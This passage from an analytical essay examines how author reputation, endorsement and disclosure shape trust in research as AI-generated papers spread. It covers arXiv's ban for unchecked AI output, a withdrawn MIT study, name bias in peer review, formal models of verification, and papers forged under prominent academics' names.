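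Lerner and Tetlock added that accountability reduces errors caused by inattention but does little to reduce errors that people would need special training to avoid. This limit matters a great deal for AI-generated proofs.

### arXiv's one-year ban

Most papers on arXiv appear there before any referee has seen them. In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI system wrote. Such evidence includes invented references and a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text. After the ban, arXiv will take these authors' new papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

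The rule punishes people for how they worked, a feature that Lerner and Tetlock's review would support. An author who checked a theorem carefully and still got it wrong is not punished. The rule also concerns errors that any author could have caught, so the detection rate is close to 1 and the check takes little effort.

Even so, the incentive to run that check can be weak. Suppose one AI-assisted draft in twenty contains an invented reference, and a search that takes effort worth 0.01 in the model's units would catch 95 per cent of them. The author can delete a fake reference and still publish, so searching does not put the benefit of signing at risk. If a published fake has a 0.02 chance of being exposed, and exposure brings a loss of 10, the search reduces the author's expected loss by 0.0095, slightly less than the effort it takes. If automatic screening raised the chance of exposure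 to 0.5, a loss of only 0.5 would be enough to make the search worthwhile.

Good screening would therefore do more than a long ban, and the main doubt about the ban is whether moderators can enforce it. The fabricated references Topaz's team found were correctly formatted, on topic and attributed to real researchers, so a moderator skimming the list would not notice them. Software can detect them, but about 9 per cent of the references the team's system flagged were false alarms, so a ban that rests on incontrovertible evidence needs a person to confirm each case.

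People also disagree about how serious the offence is. In a commentary on the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argued that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that correction may be more proportionate when one or two incidental references are fake, as in 91 per cent of the affected papers, and that many of these are probably honest mistakes. PLOS, a large publisher, does not automatically treat fake references as misconduct, which requires intent.

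The ban does not cover subtle errors. A false lemma in the middle of an AI-generated proof is not incontrovertible evidence of carelessness, since a diligent author might have missed it too. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar complaint about the audit, telling Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations of real papers are a bigger problem and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

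Authors who fear the ban can use a reference checker to remove invented references and still not read the proof. Moderators and readers would then find it harder to tell careless authors from careful ones, because an invented reference suggests that the author was careless with the rest of the paper too.

### The MIT paper on materials discovery

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of a large American company that supposedly gave an AI tool to more than a thousand scientists looking for new materials. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Nobody has established that AI produced the paper's data.

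The student was the sole author and so the only formal endorser. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, were both at MIT and publicly praised the work. Many readers had heard of them but knew nothing about the student.

Neither economist was well placed to detect a problem. The data came from a company the paper did not name, and a reader would have needed to know how materials laboratories work to find the account implausible. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials science asked the two economists how the tool worked and how the company had measured its effects. They could not resolve the questions and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review.

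On 16 May 2025, MIT announced it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the student had submitted it. Acemoglu and Autor disavowed the paper in the same terms. MIT said the student was no longer at the university.

The doubts reached MIT about two months after the paper appeared, which is fast for science. The praise may have helped by drawing the attention of people outside economics who could judge the paper. A famous endorser can therefore make a wrong claim more likely to be exposed, even without having checked it. Voevodsky's remark about trusted authors supports the opposite conclusion, but he had in mind technical arguments that looked familiar, whereas this was a startling result reported in newspapers.

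The student lost a place at MIT and probably a career in economics. The two professors suffered some embarrassment but no visible professional penalty. This is roughly what the research on retractions would predict for eminent people who were not authors and who reported the problem themselves. It also means the professors never had much at stake in their praise, although readers may have given it more weight than the student's signature.

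Citing student privacy, MIT did not publish its review. Other economists know that the paper failed, but MIT has not told them which check would have caught the problem.

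## Whether readers draw the right conclusions from names

Readers of the MIT paper may have given too much weight to praise from two famous economists who had not checked its data. Readers in the small model never make this mistake because they know every quantity Bayes' theorem requires, but real readers often know little beyond the endorser's name.

### One paper under two names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022, *Nobel and novice*) measured how much a name alone can change a judgement. They used a finance paper co-written by two of them, the economics Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career researcher Sabiou Inoua, who were at the same university. A journal sent it to reviewers with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

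Of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw Smith's. These percentages come from 313 reports by people who had agreed to review the paper before learning who wrote it.

Everyone read the same text, so the difference cannot reflect its quality. It could still be partly reasonable, because referees can't see how carefully authors handled their data, and a laureate's record is some evidence about that. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's organisation, figures and tables more highly, which they could judge for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person does. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, who would never learn their names.

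Even a reasonable allowance for an author's name leads to overconfidence if both the referee and the editor make it. Suppose the referee's reading of a paper should multiply the odds that its claim is true by 3, and the author's record should multiply them by another 3. An editor who starts from even odds should end at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the referee's report already reflects the author's record and the editor allows for it again, the editor ends at 27 to 1, or 96 per cent.

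Some readers may instead give too little weight to an author's reputation. The economists Card and DellaVigna studied four economics journals and found that papers by much-published authors were later cited more than other papers with the same referee ratings. A survey in which specialists compared pairs of papers found no sign that this was because economists cite famous colleagues too readily. Card and DellaVigna infer that referees and editors were trying to support less established authors. Huber and colleagues tested one paper and one laureate, so their result shows that a name can have a very large effect, but not that referees usually favour famous authors this much.

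### Names at a machine-learning conference

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, hides authors' names from its reviewers but lets authors post their papers on arXiv beforehand, where reviewers can see who wrote them. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 18,000 submissions, comparing papers that were on arXiv before reviewing began with papers that appeared there only after the decisions or not at all.

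*Prestige over merit* (2025) surveys earlier research and finds that an author's institution is the most consistently documented source of advantage in peer review. When authors' institutions were sorted into ten tiers of prestige, each step up in the authors' average tier went with a rating 0.050 points higher on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10 if reviewers could not look up the authors, and 0.071 points higher if they could.

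About 70 per cent of the steeper slope appeared even when names were hidden, and probably reflects something in the papers themselves. The remaining 0.021 points per tier may be due to status. This adds up to about 0.19 points over the whole range of tiers, and when Zhao and colleagues looked only at first authors, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Authors who post early also tend to come from more prestigious institutions, so Zhao and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The bound is not firm, because nobody knows how many reviewers looked up the authors. If few did, the effect on those reviewers must have been larger than the average effect.

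Reputation made the most difference for papers close to the line between rejection and acceptance, where a small shift matters most. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compared borderline conference papers with equal scores. In 2021, 55.7 per cent of those with an author from a top-25 institution got in, against 45.2 per cent of the rest. In 2025 the figures were 48.3 and 44.9 per cent. By the study's strictest test, the overall gap could have been due to chance.

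Readers who ask an AI system for a second opinion may still be influenced by names. Zhao and colleagues had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions several times, changing only a line about the author. Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described a senior researcher with over 100,000 citations than when it described a less established one.

Huber and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names from referees, which works best if it is mandatory. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* found that when a large physics publisher encouraged authors to remove their names but did not require it, better-known first authors were less likely to do so. A referee could then take a missing name as a hint that the author is not well known, by the same reasoning Grossman applied to the seller of apples.

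### Ignore, verify or trust

Referees are supposed to read the papers they judge. Most other readers must first decide whether a paper is worth checking at all, and Kuhle models how they use names to do so. In the model, an author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that a paper by that author is right, and readers know it. Using a right result is worth V to a reader, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking a paper costs c. A reader has three options:

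- Ignore the paper, which is worth 0.
- Trust it without checking, which is worth ρV − (1−ρ)D on average.
- Verify it and use it only if it is right, which is worth ρV − c.

Checking a claim is better than ignoring it if ρV > c, and better than trusting it if (1 − ρ)D > c. Readers therefore check claims only from authors whose reputation ρ lies between c/V and 1 − c/D, which excludes authors who are almost always wrong or almost always right.

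Take V = 1 and D = 2, so that a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good.

| Cost of checking (c) | Readers ignore authors with reputations | Readers check | Readers trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| two-thirds or more | below two-thirds | nobody | above two-thirds |

Suppose an author with a reputation of 0.4 and another with a reputation of 0.8 each write 100 papers. When checking costs 0.2, readers check all 200, use the 120 that are right and discard the rest. When checking costs 0.5, they ignore the first author's papers and lose 40 right results. They trust the second author and use all 100 of that author's papers, 20 of which are wrong.

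As writing a paper takes less effort, authors produce more papers, but readers have no more time to check them. A reader who spends an hour on one paper therefore passes over more others. In the limit where writing takes no effort, the number of papers grows without bound while the number that readers check stays the same. Almost every paper then goes unchecked, and whether readers use it depends only on its author's reputation.

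When papers take less work to produce, the editor in Achim's model learns less from a paper's scope, but Kuhle's readers depend more on the author's name. If AI reduces the work of checking a paper faster than the work of writing one, readers start checking papers by both unknown and established authors again.

Kuhle cites the experiment with Smith and Inoua as support, since referees let the laureate's paper through far more often. Another of its results fits the model less well, because it suggests that a famous name can attract more readers as well as perhaps making them more lenient. Huber and colleagues named an author in some invitations, and 38.5 per cent of the people who replied agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith's, compared with 28.5 per cent when it was Inoua's.

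Readers could try to do without names by asking an AI system what the literature as a whole concludes. Kuhle shows that this works only while enough papers are independent of each other. Suppose careful papers on some yes-or-no question are right 80 per cent of the time, and all the others are AI-written and repeat one system's answer. When that answer is wrong, most papers will still be right if fewer than 37.5 per cent are AI-written. Above that share, the summary will repeat the mistake unless the system writing it can identify the papers that copied the answer and give them less weight, so readers would again need to know who or what is behind each paper.

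### A reputation from before AI

In Kuhle's model, each author's reputation is a fixed number, so someone who starts writing a hundred times as many papers remains exactly as reliable. Kuhle mentions that reputations may come from work published before the flood of AI-written papers, but does not model whether those reputations would still be accurate.

Readers may draw the wrong conclusions from a name. Suppose that a scientist checked all of their past papers by hand and 95 per cent were right, and that the same scientist now signs the unchecked output of an AI system that is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a reader gains 1 from trusting a correct paper and loses 2 from trusting a wrong one. Readers who go by the old record expect to gain 0.85 per paper, but on average they lose 0.2. The signature looks the same as before, but the old record measured the scientist's own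 work and checking, which the new papers lack.

Nothing in Kuhle's model discourages an author from doing this, because an author loses nothing when a paper is wrong. Authors also gain more from papers that readers use, so the most trusted authors write the most. With the benefits Kuhle uses for the diagrams, a trusted author writes twice as many papers as an ignored one.

A person's position can mislead readers much as a record can. In May 2026, three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom in their own journal. At least nine of its 31 references were to articles that don't exist or named the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. However those errors arose, readers could reasonably expect journal editors to check their references.

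Exposed errors should eventually correct an outdated reputation, but this can take a long time. Suppose a scientist has published fifty papers that nobody has faulted, then signs fifty unchecked ones from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the new papers are wrong, and three of these errors surface at the exposure rate of 0.3. A reader who looks at the whole record sees three errors in a hundred papers and concludes that the scientist is right 97 per cent of the time, but the next paper has only an 80 per cent chance of being right.

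A more suspicious reader can do better. Suppose this reader starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a careful endorser has stopped checking. With the worked example's error rates for careful and blind endorsers, one exposed error raises that probability to about 30 per cent, and each claim with no exposed error lowers it slightly. On average, the probability reaches 50 per cent only after about 40 signed claims, or about 240 if the exposure rate is 0.05.

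Even these figures hold only if errors are discovered immediately. Someone who signs forty AI-generated papers in a month could mislead readers about all of them before anyone discovers the first error.

People may react to errors more sharply than this reader does. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which trust fell faster after failures than it rose after successes. It suggests that one serious error is enough to make someone doubt advice they expected to be nearly always right. But a scientist's readers may never hear about the error.

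A strong reaction to a retraction can also lead readers to distrust the wrong papers. Citations to the author's earlier work fall, which makes sense if the author was always careless. But if the errors began when the author started signing unchecked AI output, the earlier papers are as reliable as before. Readers who can't tell which papers relied on AI will trust the new ones too much until the errors are found, and then trust the old ones too little.

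### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that speaking confidently works like a stake. A confident speaker accepts a larger loss if the message proves unreliable, and this gives listeners a reason to believe it. Their experiments on ordinary conversation suggest that speakers who are confident and wrong lose more trust than speakers who are hesitant and wrong.

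Psychologists have since found that listeners also consider the evidence behind a speaker's confidence. Listeners largely forgave confident speakers who had strong evidence but turned out to be wrong, and they lost trust in those who were right but had only weak evidence.

People who judge evidence as well as outcomes would think less of someone who signed a theorem without understanding the proof, even if the theorem was correct. This is encouraging for the stake account, because readers could then penalise blind endorsement before an error surfaced, and a careful endorser who had bad luck would lose less. But readers would need to know what the endorser had checked, and they can't learn that from a signature.

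*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial with about 330 participants that compared two versions of a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, one certain and one that admitted uncertainty. Both groups at first trusted the government representative equally. After they read conflicting information, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the certain version.

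Admitting uncertainty thus preserved some trust later without measurably affecting trust at the start. Scientists who sign a paper can do something similar, as Padhi did by separating the proved results from the results that only fit the data. But the participants in these experiments judged strangers' claims over a few minutes, while scientists judging a colleague also have a long record to go by and perhaps a friendship or a grudge.

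### Telling readers that AI helped

Disclosing the use of AI could prevent some of the confusion about outdated reputations. If the scientist with a hundred papers had marked the fifty AI-generated ones, readers could have judged the two groups separately. They would see three exposed errors among the marked papers and none among the others. Knowing that only 30 per cent of errors surface, they could correctly estimate that ten of the fifty marked papers were wrong.

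But authors may expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use. *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that a majority of academics now use AI tools, and that fear of bias against AI discourages many of them from saying so. Universities have not agreed on which uses are acceptable, so an academic who discloses cannot be sure what readers will infer.

The fear has some basis. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't mention it. These experiments concerned tasks such as grading students' work, so they are weak evidence of how much disclosure would lower a reader's confidence in a scientific paper's main result.

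Whether readers should trust a paper less because it discloses AI use depends on which authors disclose. Suppose authors write 50 of 100 papers without AI, and 46 of these are right. Another 20 come from authors who used AI, checked the output carefully and disclosed its use, and 18 are right. The last 30 come from authors who used AI, checked little and disclosed nothing, and 20 are right. Then 90 per cent of the papers with a disclosure are right, compared with 66 of the 80 without one, or about 83 per cent, so readers would be wrong to trust a paper more because it lacks a disclosure.

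If every author who used AI disclosed it, readers would be right to be more cautious about papers with a disclosure, because 76 per cent of them would be correct, compared with 92 per cent of those without one. Careful authors who used AI would then lose some of readers' trust because of the careless ones. They could limit this by also describing how they checked, as Freiberg did.

### Stolen names

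A name on a paper can inform readers only if that person chose to sign it. In November 2026, Seher Asaf reported on a group of obscure journals in *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names*, in Times Higher Education. Google Scholar had alerted Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, to a new paper under his name. It was loosely related to his research, but he had not written it, and he thought it looked AI-generated.

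Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. It told him the article was gone, but the paper was still online under somebody else's name, and two days later it had a third author. One of the journal's sister titles had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Several of the academics named in the journals confirmed that they had not written the papers or agreed to the use of their names.

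All three journals' web addresses date from 2026, though their sites offer papers supposedly published years earlier. The journals charge authors up to $200, and Said worries that a new doctoral student who sees his name there might think it a respectable place to publish. Times Higher Education's *Identity theft victims back legal action against journals* described an earlier case, in which a publisher of 56 journals falsely listed eminent scientists as editors, apparently to attract paying authors. AI has since made it easy to produce the papers as well.

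In May 2026, NBC News described a network of fake journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers within a few months. One of the papers appeared on the Google Scholar profile of New York University professor Vasant Dhar, according to *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026).

In *False authorship* (2025), the software engineer Spinellis investigated a journal that had printed an AI-generated article under Spinellis's name. At least 48 of the journal's 53 articles with the fewest references appeared to be AI-generated. Other papers cited the forged article three times within a few months, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026).

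A stolen name carries no stake, because the forger loses nothing if the paper is wrong, and the person who could lose standing had no chance to check it or refuse. Suppose that a careful scientist's own papers are right 98 per cent of the time, but one in ten papers under the scientist's name is forged and wrong. A reader who cannot tell which are genuine should give any paper with that name about an 88 per cent chance of being right. The forgeries make the scientist's care less useful to readers, even though the scientist has done nothing differently.

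Victims may also find it hard to get their names removed. The publisher Elsevier told The Scientist, for *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing*, that except in very limited cases it does not remove a published article, or an author's name from it, solely because the author was added without consent. One researcher whose name was used this way feared that the paper would stay on the record permanently.

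Some papers list authors who do not exist. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes invented researchers with names that language models produce repeatedly, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Nobody can lose standing over these papers or answer questions about them.

Forgery is much easier to expose than a false lemma. Anyone can write to the supposed author and ask, and publishers could confirm authors' identities before printing a paper. But somebody has to become suspicious first. Jure Leskovec, another Stanford computer scientist, knew nothing about the paper under his name until Times Higher Education emailed him.
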